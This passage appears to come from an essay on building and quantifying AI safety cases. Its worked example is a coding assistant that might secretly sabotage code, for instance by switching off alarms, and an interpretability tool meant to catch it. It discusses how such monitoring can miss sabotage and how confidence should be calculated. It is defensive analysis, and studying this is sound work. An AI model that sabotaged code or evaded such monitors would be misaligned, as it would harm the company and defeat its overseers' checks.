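- **Minor:** One doubt is below the threshold, but many of them together might not be. For example, people may have to judge warnings that a code-checking tool can't resolve, and "10 might be OK, but not 100".
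- **Manageable:** A group of minor doubts is below the threshold, counting both their number and their combined severity.
- **Negligible:** Even many doubts of the same kind are below the threshold, such as warnings about programming style.

Only negligible doubts and manageable groups of minor ones may remain in the finished case.

Whether D12 qualifies depends on what happens after the reviewers make a mistake. They found all 59 hidden features, but they could still have a miss rate of almost 5%. The remaining risk may be minor if experienced engineers also check every change the assistant makes, but it could be significant if the assistant can release code on its own.

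The company shouldn't accept D11, because it has no good estimate of how likely D11 is, and at worst the interpreter would miss real sabotage. The number of doubts also matters. One wrong label among a million is a minor doubt, but the sample of 300 discarded labels couldn't rule out about 10,000 wrong ones. The company can't call those doubts manageable until it has shown that the labels on features linked to sabotage are right.

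Residual doubts also differ in where they arise. Barrett and colleagues summarise three categories from Bloomfield and Rushby and suggest a fourth. The examples are from the invented case.

| Category | What is in doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deductiveness | Whether the subclaims really entail the conclusion | W1 to W4 might leave out a condition that nobody noticed. |
| Evidential | The evidence, especially small weaknesses shared by several items | Every test used the same learned dictionary. |
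| Interior | Whether a logically valid step is sound where the company uses it | A general argument about coding assistants may not suit this company's unusual codebase. |
| Contextual | Events outside the developer's control | Employees start using the assistant for work that nobody expected. |

Barrett and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and a careful top claim would already state the conditions of use. The contextual category is still useful for AI because people keep finding new uses for the same model.

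Barrett and colleagues also found that Assurance 2.0 has no method for assessing the risk of a residual doubt, which is a serious problem when the harm is new. In their cyberattack example, the developer can't foresee every novel attack, so it monitors for attacks after release. The monitoring might be too slow, and the developer has to assess the risk of that doubt without knowing what kind of attack the monitoring might miss. The researchers suggest putting more emphasis on resilience. For the invented company, this could mean keeping clean backups and limiting what the assistant can change, so that sabotage would do less damage even if the interpreter missed it.

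### Which defeater to tackle first

A safety team can't investigate everything at once. Barrett and colleagues propose to begin with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument. Next come those that would require the largest changes to the system or the argument if they were true, since such changes can make earlier work useless. The team ranks the rest by a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{w_P P + w_I I}{w_E E}$$

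Here $P$ is the estimated probability that the defeater is true, $I$ is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater, and $E$ is the effort needed to investigate it. Each lies between 0 and 1. The team sets the weights $w$ beforehand.

They compare two defeaters from the cyberattack case. One is that new kinds of attack may go undetected for weeks. The other is that managers may resist shutting the model down. Refuting the first would raise confidence in the claim above from 0.17 to 0.25, and refuting the second would raise it to 0.20. With invented probabilities and efforts, and all weights equal to 1, the scores are

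$$\frac{0.75 + 0.08}{0.6} \approx 1.38 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{0.65 + 0.03}{0.8} = 0.85.$$

The team should therefore start with undetected attacks. But impact barely affects this result, because its values are much smaller than the probabilities. If the impact of the second defeater doubled, its score would rise only to 0.89. Barrett and colleagues note the difference in scale and recommend testing how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Another remedy would be to multiply probability by impact, so that a likely defeater with little impact would get a low score.

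It also worries me that effort counts only in the last step. D11 challenges an inference and could force the company to rebuild much of its case, so it would come before D7. Yet D11 might take months of research, while someone could settle D7 in ten minutes by checking the log. The company should do the quick checks first, especially when a bad result would mean repeating other tests.

The score also treats defeaters as independent. Barrett and colleagues give several reasons they might not be, such as one evaluation providing evidence about two defeaters. The company's staged sabotage provides evidence about both D1 and D5, so the company should count the effort once and rank the two together.

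### A card for a mislabelled feature

Marking a defeater "false" doesn't show who refuted it or how. In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues propose a standard form for recording this. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and arranged the form around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. The form also has a field for the type of defeater, based on existing classifications such as the one in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025).

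The card below applies the form to one invented instance of D1.

| Part of the card | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | ID, tag and type | LAB-01; mislabelled feature; evidence-based |
| | Version, date and status | Version 2; October 2026; mitigated |
| What? | Affected nodes | W1, and every other finding that relies on these labels |
| | Description | One feature has the label "retrying failed requests" but is also active when the assistant switches off an alarm. |
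| | Source | People checked 2,000 discarded features that were more active in staged sabotage than in honest work. |
| Why? | Rationale | The label kept the feature off the shortlist, so nobody searched the recordings for it. |
| | Underlying assumption | Real sabotage would activate the same features as staged sabotage. |
| | Severity | High: the feature could have been active during sabotage without anyone noticing. |
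| Who? | Automated | The interpreter wrote the label. A model from another developer scored it. |
| | Human | Two interpretability researchers and a security engineer, none of whom had worked on the labels |
| When? | Trigger | The assistant edits code for alarms or monitoring. |
| | Frequency | One such label among the 2,000. The company repeats the check after every fine-tuning. |
| | Phase | Before the internal trial |
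| Where? | Component | The labelling step |
| | Operational context | Coding tasks that involve alarms |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation | The interpreter sorted each feature's passages into groups and labelled all 2,000 features again. People read the 140 places where this feature was active in the recordings and found only code for retrying requests. |
| | Reliability and validity | In a test, the reviewers caught 19 of 20 deliberately wrong labels. |
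| | Limitations | One researcher thinks that the alarm passages show ordinary maintenance. |
| | Residual risks | Other wrong labels may remain, especially on features that are active only in kinds of sabotage the company didn't stage. |
| Comments | Notes | Reopen this card if anyone shows that D11 is true. |

Filling in the card shows that a new label isn't enough to repair the argument. The company's measured claim covered only the 400 shortlisted features, and this feature, which was active 140 times, wasn't among them. The company has to add it to that claim and explain why those activations were harmless. That explanation depends on people having read the code correctly.

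Gohar and colleagues found that many published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work", and that the form made people explain how something would fail. They recommend the cards particularly where one team develops a safety case and another maintains it. They have described only two case studies in detail, and leave studies of how other people use the cards to future work.

A complete card can still describe an inadequate repair. One example card concerns a drone whose sensors disagree about nearby obstacles, for instance when something partly blocks the view or the radar picks up clutter. The mitigation keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which wouldn't help with radar clutter. The card does list the failure of several sensors as a residual risk, and its status is still "open", so a reviewer can at least see the mismatch.

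Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out awkward defeaters or concentrates on unimportant ones to make its case look strong. The invented company could do this by producing hundreds of careful cards about individual labels and none about D11. Gohar and colleagues suggest formal criteria for completeness, defeaters drawn automatically from logs and past failures, and third-party assessment.

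## Weighing one machine finding

Assurance 2.0 gives each claim one of three values, but neither that value nor a count of refuted defeaters shows how much a clean report from an interpreter should change anyone's confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that confidence is supposed to rise as a team resolves doubts, but that the method doesn't define by how much.

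For a single finding, the company can do better by measuring how often its interpreter is wrong in each direction.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the invented company tests its interpreter on 50 flawed model organisms, which reason about sabotage somewhere in their transcripts, and on 40 sound models, which don't. The company runs the whole procedure, including the human review, on each model.

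| | "Clean" | Problem reported |
|---|---|---|
| 50 flawed models | 5 | 45 |
| 40 sound models | 32 | 8 |

The interpreter misses 10% of the flawed models and clears 80% of the sound ones. Its miss rate is far lower than published auditing agents have achieved on more open-ended tasks.

Forensic scientists often express the value of a result like this as a likelihood ratio. As Fenton and Neil (2021), in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence*, explain, this is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Let $C$ be the useful claim that the assistant did not reason about sabotage in these transcripts, and let $E$ be a clean report. Then

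$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)} = \frac{0.8}{0.1} = 8.$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds of $C$ after the report are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the company starts with a probability of 0.5, the odds go from 1 to 8, and the probability rises to 8/9, or about 0.89.

But five misses in 50 is a small sample. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.20, which halves the ratio to 4 and gives a final probability of 0.80. The 80% clearance rate is also uncertain, but this matters less because its lower bound of about 0.67 would, on its own, only reduce the ratio from 8 to 6.7.

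The company should therefore accept more false alarms if this reduces misses. With no false alarms and the same miss rate, the ratio would be 10. With a miss rate of 2% and false alarms on half of the sound models, it would be 25.

### Weight of evidence and final probability

Strong evidence doesn't always make a claim probable. Bloomfield and Rushby give the standard medical example. A test detects every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, and 1% of the population has the disease. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10, yet someone who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of having the disease. When psychologists put this problem to people, the average answer was 85%.

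Conversely, a company that was already 99% sure that the assistant was safe will still be 99% sure after a report from an interpreter that answers at random.

Confirmation measures separate the contribution of the evidence from what people believed beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including one that John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1921 and one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed during their wartime codebreaking:

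$$\text{Keynes}(C,E) = \log \frac{P(C \mid E)}{P(C)}, \qquad \text{Good}(C,E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \neg C)}.$$

Keynes' and Good's measures are both zero when the evidence is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. With base-10 logarithms, the clean report scores 0.25 on Keynes' measure and 0.90 on Good's.

Keynes' and Good's measures can rank evidence differently. Suppose one report raises a probability from 0.5 to 0.9 and another raises one from 0.1 to 0.3. Keynes' measure is higher for the second report (0.48 against 0.26), because that report tripled the probability, while Good's is higher for the first (0.95 against 0.59). Bloomfield and Rushby expect the measures to agree when the evidence is strong, and see value in asking assessors to think about the evidence in more than one way.

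They call a Keynes score of 0.26 "rather lukewarm". But if a claim starts with a probability of 0.5, its Keynes score cannot exceed 0.30, because the probability can at most double. For a claim that starts at 0.9, the limit is 0.05. A fixed threshold for this measure would therefore reject even conclusive evidence for a claim that people already believed. Good's measure has no such ceiling, so it is the better choice here.

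In Assurance 2.0, a confirmation measure helps assessors decide whether the evidence justifies the claim. If it does, they treat the claim as true in the argument. The final probability, $P(C \mid E)$, then shows how confident they are in the claim, and the rest of the case uses this number. If the company reported only the final probability, it could be high because of a confident starting assumption, even if the test was worthless.

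Both numbers should be about the useful claim, not the measured one. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate this with a playing card. Seeing an ace establishes that the card is an ace but leaves the probability that it is red at one half. Similarly, the company's log can establish beyond reasonable doubt that the record contains no suspicious activation but provide little evidence about whether the assistant reasoned about sabotage.

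### When the trial doesn't carry over

The ratio of 8 assumes that the interpreter works as well on the assistant as it did in the trial. This may not hold, because planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones (D11).

Suppose there is a probability of 0.3 that the trial results don't carry over, and that in this case the interpreter reports "clean" 80% of the time whether or not the assistant reasons about sabotage. The probability of a clean report on a flawed assistant is then

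$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.31.$$

The probability for a sound assistant is still 0.8, so the ratio falls to $0.8/0.31 \approx 2.6$ and the final probability to 0.72.

To see how much a better trial result would help, let $s$ be the share of sound models that the interpreter clears, $m$ the share of flawed models that it misses, and $t$ the probability of non-transfer. The ratio is

$$\frac{s}{(1-t)\,m + t\,s} \;\le\; \frac{s}{t\,s} = \frac{1}{t},$$

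because $(1-t)\,m$ can't be negative. However well the interpreter scores in the trial, the ratio can't exceed $1/t$. With $t = 0.3$, the limit is 3.3.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio | Good | Keynes | Final probability, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates observed in the trial | 8 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Observed rates, $t = 0.3$ | 2.6 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
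| Upper bound on the miss rate, $t = 0.3$ | 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Miss rate of zero, $t = 0.3$ | 3.3 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.77 |

Eliminating every miss would raise the final probability from 0.72 to only 0.77. Reducing $t$ to 0.1 and leaving the miss rate alone would raise it to about 0.82. If the company requires a ratio of at least 10 to accept a finding, no interpreter can meet this standard unless $t$ is 0.1 or less.

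The limit holds as long as an interpreter whose trial doesn't carry over reports "clean" at least as often as a working one does on sound models. If it can't detect the assistant's sabotage, it might report "clean" every time, and the ratio would be slightly lower, at 2.3. If it raised an alarm half the time, a clean report would be some evidence that the interpreter was working, and the ratio could exceed $1/t$.

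The company can also easily estimate the wrong $t$. The ratio depends on the probability that the trial doesn't carry over *if the assistant reasons about sabotage*. For a sound assistant, the example assumes that the interpreter reports "clean" 80% of the time whether or not the trial carries over. The company might correctly believe that its interpreter works on most assistants, but an assistant that sabotages code could be unusual in ways that also make it hard to interpret.

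Forensic science has the same problem with DNA. Thompson, Taroni and Aitken, in *How the Probability of a False Positive Affects the Value of DNA Evidence*, argue that even a small chance of a false positive can matter a great deal, though a number of experts testified when DNA evidence was new that false positives were impossible. Suppose that one unrelated person in a billion would match a sample, and that the laboratory wrongly reports a match one time in 1,000. The formula above, with $s = 1$ and the laboratory's error rate as $t$, then gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 for a reported match, not a billion. Reducing the laboratory's error rate would therefore help much more than using a more discriminating DNA test, which would add almost nothing.

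### Why another run adds little

The company could try to strengthen its finding by running the interpreter again. If $E_1$ is the first finding and $E_2$ the second, Bloomfield and Rushby show that

$$\frac{P(C \mid E_1 \land E_2)}{P(C \mid E_1)} = \frac{P(E_2 \mid C \land E_1)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1)}.$$

The left side is the factor by which the second finding raises the probability of the claim. It is largest when $E_2$ is unlikely given $E_1$ alone but likely if the claim is also true. A program that has already passed many tests is likely to pass more, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code.

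In the invented case with $t = 0.3$, after one clean report the company should expect a second with a probability of about 0.76. If the claim is true, that probability is 0.80. The second report therefore raises the probability of the claim by a factor of only $0.80/0.76 \approx 1.06$, from 0.72 to 0.76. All further clean reports together would add less than one percentage point, even if the runs' ordinary errors were independent. Repeated runs can correct for a chance error in one run, but not for a problem that would make the interpreter fail on this assistant every time.

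Suppose the second finding comes from a classifier that uses the assistant's raw activity and needs neither the dictionary nor the labels. It has the same trial scores and a 0.3 probability of non-transfer, independent of the interpreter's. The company should assign a probability of only 0.66 to a clean result from it, so a clean result raises the claim's probability by a factor of about 1.21, to 0.87.

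This gain depends on the two methods failing for different reasons. If the company tested both on planted flaws, D11 could apply to both. If $c$ is the probability of a failure that affects every method in the same way, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed $1/c$, no matter how many methods the company adds. Barrett and colleagues discuss a similar choice in their cyberattack case, where a developer could monitor both criminal chat groups and reports from companies' security teams. The diversity of these sources depends on how often one reveals an attack that the other misses. The company could likewise compare which flawed models its interpreter and its classifier missed in the trial.

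Repeated agreement can reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models a police line-up in which a witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. The line-up may also be biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect has a 50% prior probability of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few, each additional witness mainly makes it more likely that the line-up was biased. Gunn and colleagues see the same reasoning in an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant whom all the judges had found guilty.

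The same thing can happen to the invented company. Assume that a working interpreter raises false alarms at random in 20% of its runs on a sound model, while a failing one always reports "clean". Starting from 0.5, two clean runs give a probability of 0.71, five give 0.64 and twenty give 0.51. A working interpreter would almost certainly have raised at least one false alarm in twenty runs, so twenty clean reports in a row suggest that it isn't working. This doesn't apply if false alarms come from fixed properties of a model, because the interpreter would then give the same result each time.

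A better use of the extra runs is to stage sabotage by the assistant itself and include some of those recordings in the search. If the interpreter misses them, the company learns that the trial's results don't apply to the assistant. If it finds them, $t$ should fall somewhat, though not to zero, because staged sabotage may be easier to detect than real sabotage.

Using different AI models as interpreters doesn't guarantee diverse evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that all read the same feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether the final decision came from a majority vote or from a judge that could also see the original material. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added. In the company's case, such a record would show that two interpreters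 had used the same dictionary and labels.

### Who sets the numbers

The trial provides estimates of $s$ and $m$, but people have to choose the starting probability and $t$.

The starting probability of 0.5 is only a convenient example. An engineer who thinks sabotage is rare might start at 0.95, and a ratio of 2.6 would raise that to 0.98. A sceptic who starts at 0.2 would reach only 0.39. Both can accept the same ratio, so the company should publish it separately and let readers apply their own starting probabilities.

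Testing can put some limits on $t$. If the interpreter works on all nine kinds of flawed model tested, the upper bound used for the discarded labels puts $t$ below about 0.28. Getting below 0.05 would take 59 kinds. Choosing $t$ still requires judgement, however, because the bound treats the assistant as a random draw from the kinds that the company tested, an assumption that D11 puts in doubt.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest ways to make such judgements easier. Experts can choose from a verbal scale on which "very confident" stands for 0.99, "confident" for 0.9, "neutral" for 0.5 and "surprised" for 0.1. Assessors can also check their answers for consistency, because Keynes' measure has the same value whether calculated from $P(C \mid E)/P(C)$ or from $P(E \mid C)/P(E)$. Suppose an assessor says that a clean report would raise her probability that the assistant is sound from 0.5 to 0.9, a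 ratio of 1.8, but also that she expects a clean report 80% of the time from a sound assistant and 55% of the time overall, a ratio of about 1.45. The two ratios should be equal, so she needs to revise at least one answer.

Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 gives neither a procedure for obtaining these probabilities nor a threshold for sufficient weight. They also report that, in interviews with 19 safety-case practitioners, only one viewed quantitative methods positively, while 13 viewed them negatively. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single number.

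Barrett and colleagues propose having language models make the estimates. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was the 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini that estimated probabilities for the cyberattack defeaters, each assigned a role such as economist or technology futurist. The panel completed up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points. The final estimate was an average that gave more weight to instances whose answers had changed less between rounds.

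They tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that appeared after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Barrett and colleagues think the comparison put the panel at a disadvantage, because the human forecasters sometimes had more than six months of newer information. The panel was also more likely to be wrong when its members disagreed, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.053$).

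A panel can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If 35 of the 100 answers were "yes", a forecaster who said 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the individual questions. This matters because the panel gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. Metaculus questions also have answers that everyone can eventually check, whereas the company may never find out whether its interpreter failed on the assistant. Success on Metaculus questions is therefore only weak evidence of skill on questions like the company's.

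Agreement within the panel also doesn't rule out an error that all 50 instances share. Assigning them different roles may vary their wording and some of the considerations they raise, but they all have the same training. Weighting the instances by their consistency doesn't help either, since an instance can be consistently wrong.

In the invented case, such a panel would be one AI system estimating how far to trust a second AI's interpretation of a third. If the panel's model underestimates how often interpreters fail, its estimate of $t$ will be too low, and the company will become more confident for no good reason. A newer model might forecast much better than GPT-4o-mini, but the company would still need evidence of how well it judges this question. Barrett and colleagues expect that, for now, developers would use human experts, alone or with help from language models.

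People may find it easier to judge whether $t$ is above or below a given value than to name a value. If the company needs a likelihood ratio of at least $L$, the highest acceptable $t$ is

$$t = \frac{s/L - m}{s - m}.$$

Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.80 requires an $L$ of 4, and with the observed rates, $t$ can then be at most about 0.14. Before outside experts see the interpreter's report, the company can ask them whether there is more than a one-in-seven chance that the interpreter would be unable to detect sabotage by this assistant. If they can't agree that the chance is lower, the company shouldn't claim 0.80.

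## Carrying residual doubt up to the top claim

The likelihood ratio measures how much one finding should change a belief, but the invented company has to judge its whole case. The useful claim depends on four side-claims. The top claim, that the assistant will not sabotage the company's code during the trial, depends on the useful claim and on others higher in the tree. Some doubt remains about each of these supporting claims. Safety engineers have proposed many ways to combine such doubts, and they disagree about how much the results mean.

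### Counting the doubts that remain

The simplest method is the Baconian count. In the keypad example, Goodenough and colleagues write four eliminated defeaters out of six as 4|6, which isn't a probability. They are more interested in the two remaining defeaters than in the total, because a team can decide whether those two are worth more work.

A reviewer learns more from the count when it is broken down. The defeaters for the design review score 2|2 and those for the user logs score 2|4, so the reviewer can see that the logs are the weak part and look up the two open defeaters.

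The invented company has refuted ten of its twelve defeaters, accepted D12 and left D11 open, so its count is 10|12. That looks much better than 4|6, although two doubts remain in each case. The count also doesn't show that D11, the doubt about planted flaws, affects all four side-claims.

In the NASA report *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, Graydon (2016) traces this problem to a change in the definition. In Cohen's original version, researchers order their tests, starting with the conditions most likely to prove a hypothesis false, and each test includes all the conditions from earlier tests. Cohen's example is von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch checked that bees returned to a source of sugar on blue cardboard, then varied the source's shape, smell and other features to rule out other explanations. A hypothesis at rank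 3 has survived every condition that a hypothesis at rank 2 has, plus one more. The ranks show which hypothesis has more support but not how much more, and researchers can compare them only for similar hypotheses that faced the same tests.

Eliminative argumentation drops the order and counts every defeater as one. Graydon imagines two doubts about a software test report, that the engineers tested the wrong version and that a random memory error in the word processor corrupted the report. Eliminating either gives 1|2, although the second is barely worth mentioning. Goodenough and colleagues expect developers to leave out such trivial doubts, but Graydon replies that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubt differently. In an example from Goodenough and colleagues' 2012 report, the same argument scores 1|2 or 3|4, depending on whether the analyst counts paths through the program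 or blocks of code.

Turning the count into a probability makes this worse. Graydon describes a proposal by Duan and colleagues in which eliminating eight of ten doubts (8|10) gives more confidence than eliminating four of five (4|5). Under that rule, a team could gain confidence by splitting each of its doubts in two.

Graydon recommends giving the count a different name and telling readers that nobody has validated it. Cohen's original ranks could still help compare interpreters. For example, the company could test labels on new passages, then add passages with weak activity, then add staged sabotage. An interpreter that passes all three tests has more support for W1 than one that passes two. With a similar series of tests for each side-claim, the company could call one interpreter better supported than another if it ranked at least as high on all four side-claims. If one interpreter ranked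 higher on W1 and the other on W3, the company couldn't tell from the ranks which was better.

### The product and the sum of doubts

To estimate the probability that the useful claim is true, the company needs a probability for each side-claim. Suppose its experts are 0.95 confident in the labels (W1), 0.92 in the dictionary (W2), 0.90 in the interpreter's search and report (W3) and 0.98 in the human review (W4). These invented figures include the experts' best guess about D11. The company treats the measured claim as certain because a script can check the record.

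The useful claim follows if all four side-claims are true. The probability of this is

$$P(W_1)\, P(W_2 \mid W_1)\, P(W_3 \mid W_1 \land W_2)\, P(W_4 \mid W_1 \land W_2 \land W_3).$$

If the side-claims are independent, the conditions make no difference and the company can multiply its four figures:

$$0.95 \times 0.92 \times 0.90 \times 0.98 \approx 0.77.$$

This is the product rule. Bloomfield and Rushby justify it without assuming independence. They argue that all the claims in a sound case must be true, so anyone who assesses one of them implicitly assumes the others. The 0.90 for W3 would then already be the confidence in the search *given* accurate labels and an adequate dictionary, as the formula requires. They accept that some people will find this too aggressive. The company can avoid relying on an implicit assumption by asking its experts how confident they are in the search if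 the labels are right and the dictionary captures the computation.

The more cautious rule adds up the doubts. Imagine 100 equally likely situations in which W1 fails in 5, W2 in 8, W3 in 10 and W4 in 2. At most 25 of these situations contain a failure, and there are fewer if some failures occur together. Therefore

$$P(\text{all four hold}) \ge 1 - (0.05 + 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.02) = 0.75.$$

Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this rule, but the inequality doesn't need it. It holds however the failures are related, whereas the product can be wrong in either direction:

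| How the failures are related | Probability that all four side-claims hold |
|---|---|
| No two ever happen together | 0.75 |
| They are independent | 0.77 |
| W1, W2 and W4 fail only when W3 also fails | 0.90 |

When failures share a cause, a good estimate can lie outside the range between the two rules' results, although Bloomfield and Rushby expect it to fall within that range. If D11 is true, the labels, the dictionary and the search might all fail on the same assistant. With the four confidences held fixed, that overlap raises the chance that all the side-claims are true, because it concentrates the failures in fewer situations. This should give the company little reassurance, since new evidence for D11 would also be a reason to lower the confidences themselves.

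For $n$ claims that each have a small doubt $d$, the product rule gives $(1-d)^n$, which is close to the $1 - nd$ given by the sum of doubts. The results diverge when the doubts are larger. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that five subclaims and a side-claim at 0.90 each give 0.53 by the product rule but 0.40 by the sum of doubts.

### When the argument fails but the claim is true

The figure of 0.77 is the probability that the argument works. If it doesn't work, the assistant may still be innocent, just as Harry may be British even though his birthplace doesn't prove it. Suppose that when at least one side-claim fails, there is still a 0.5 probability that the assistant did not reason about sabotage. The company's overall belief in the useful claim is then

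$$0.77 + 0.23 \times 0.5 = 0.885.$$

The extra 0.115 comes from what the company would believe about the assistant if the argument failed, and the interpreter contributed nothing to it. The company should report both figures. If an argument has only a 0.2 chance of working, but people would trust the assistant at 0.95 even if it failed, the overall belief is 0.96. Someone who saw only the 0.96 would think the argument was excellent.

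The 0.5 also depends on how the company interprets its side-claims. If W2 is only about the recorded transcripts, it can be false only if the model did reason about sabotage, so if W2 is false, the useful claim is false too. The calculation above instead takes the side-claims to be about how reliably the method works on this assistant, and the method can be unreliable even when there was no such reasoning to find.

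### Doubts that the trial has already measured

The company has a second estimate for the useful claim. In its trial on flawed and sound models, it ran the whole procedure, and the observed error rates gave a final probability of 0.89. It would be a mistake to multiply this by 0.77 and report 0.69. The trial's misses already include those caused by bad labels, missing features, poor searches and inattentive reviewers, so the company would be subtracting the same failures twice. (The closeness of 0.89 and 0.885 is a coincidence of the invented numbers.)

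If the company uses the trial's result, it should lower that result only for doubts that the trial couldn't measure, mainly whether the trial carries over to this assistant. The company can still use the side-claims to help find out why the procedure missed a flawed model, and to see which tests to repeat after replacing a component.

The company can also check the two estimates against each other. If the experts' doubts add up to 0.25 but the procedure missed only 2% of the flawed models, either the experts are too pessimistic or the trial was too easy.

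### How quickly confidence falls

The useful claim is only one part of the company's argument. Suppose the company is also 0.95 confident that the transcripts resemble the assistant's work in the coming trial, and 0.90 confident that the assistant couldn't sabotage the code without reasoning about it in a form the dictionary captures. Confidence in the top claim is then about 0.66 by the product rule and 0.60 by the sum of doubts, even though confidence in each single claim is at least 0.90.

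Barrett and colleagues found the same problem in a small part of their cyberattack case. The claim is that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. It depends on three subclaims: that the developer detects the attack within one day, revises its safety case within five more days, and shuts the model down within one more day. Each subclaim has evidence and a side-claim about that evidence, and the step that combines the subclaims has its own side-claim, which makes seven components. Multiplying illustrative confidences between 0.6 and 0.9 for these components gives about 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the other rule gives zero.

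To reach 95% confidence in this fragment, each of the seven components would need about 99.3% under either rule. Barrett and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to reach such high confidence in any of the claims, given how little anyone understands frontier AI systems and the complicated human organisations involved. A complete safety case would have many more components, and 95% may not be enough for a serious risk.

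Bloomfield and Rushby show that the problem grows with the height of the tree. If three subclaims and a side-claim each have a confidence of 0.99, their parent has a confidence of 0.96. If four such parents support the next claim up, its confidence is 0.85. Confidence falls to about 0.5 at the third level and below 0.1 at the fourth.

Yet modern aircraft are safe, even though their assurance arguments are large. Bloomfield and Rushby explain this partly by how aircraft work. A flight controller repeats its calculations many times a second, so later calculations can correct a small error, and redundant components mask other faults. The rules don't account for this, so they underestimate the true confidence. A coding assistant has much less of this protection. A backdoor stays in the code until somebody finds it, and a single one may cause serious harm.

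### Methods that need more numbers

A Bayesian network can represent shared causes directly. It is a diagram in which each claim or cause has a table of probabilities that depends on the items with arrows leading to it. In the invented case, D11 could be a cause with arrows to all four side-claims. Suppose that D11 has a probability of 0.1 and that, if it is true, W1 to W4 hold with probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. To keep the overall confidences at 0.95, 0.92, 0.90 and 0.98, the probabilities when D11 is false must be about 0.989, 0.967, 0.956 and 1. If the side-claims are otherwise independent, the chance that all four hold is

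$$0.9 \times 0.913 + 0.1 \times 0.096 \approx 0.83.$$

This is higher than either simple rule suggests, and the calculation shows why. But the company had to supply nine probabilities instead of the four needed to calculate the product, and it has no good way to estimate most of the nine, so the more detailed result isn't necessarily more accurate.

Dempster–Shafer methods keep ignorance separate from disbelief. The company might assign 0.80 to "the labels are right" and 0.05 to "the labels are wrong", and leave 0.15 uncommitted. Its belief in W1 would then lie between 0.80 and 0.95. This suits D11, because a single probability of 0.5 could mean either that nobody has investigated the doubt or that the evidence is evenly balanced.

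The method also requires a lot of input. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) notes that one version needs four values for every claim at the bottom of the tree and at least three for every argument step. For the four side-claims and the step that uses them, the company would have to provide at least 19 values.

Diemert and Weber propose a small programming language that lets people express confidence in words. For example, "high" confidence definitely includes values from 0.6 to 0.8 and partly includes values just outside that range, down to 0.5 and up to 0.9. Users write rules for combining these words, such as "if either premise is low, the conclusion is low", and reviewers can read the rules without much mathematics. Defeaters, which count against a claim, can also be more or less credible.

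The choice of rule matters as much here as it does with numbers. Certus has a built-in rule that averages the confidence levels below a claim. If three side-claims were "certain" and the fourth had "zero" confidence, averaging would still give "high", although the useful claim needs all four, so the company would have to write its own rule. Taking the lowest level would handle this example, but it would give "high" for any number of "high" claims, ignoring how small doubts add up. Diemert and Weber demonstrate Certus on part of an automotive safety case and leave a formal definition of the language to later work.

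### Plausible examples and implausible results

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster–Shafer or similar methods, and two used other methods. By altering the examples published with the proposals, they found that every method could produce an implausible result.

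They also found little evidence that any of the methods would give safety engineers trustworthy results. Researchers who propose such a method usually present an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer, and seldom test the method in an experiment or against historical cases. The calculations for the invented company have the same limitation, and its confidences are plausible because someone chose plausible numbers.

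Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the 12 methods have to both measure confidence in an argument and detect whether it is sound, and that probabilities are bad at detecting soundness. In Assurance 2.0, people first check the logic and the evidence, and calculate probabilities only for cases that pass. Even then, Bloomfield and Rushby say that the absolute values "carry little significance". They use the numbers to compare arguments for the same system, or to find the weak parts of one argument. In 2024 they still planned to try their two rules on Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. They have since developed a method with different rules for independent and dependent subclaims, and report that the counterexamples don't affect it.

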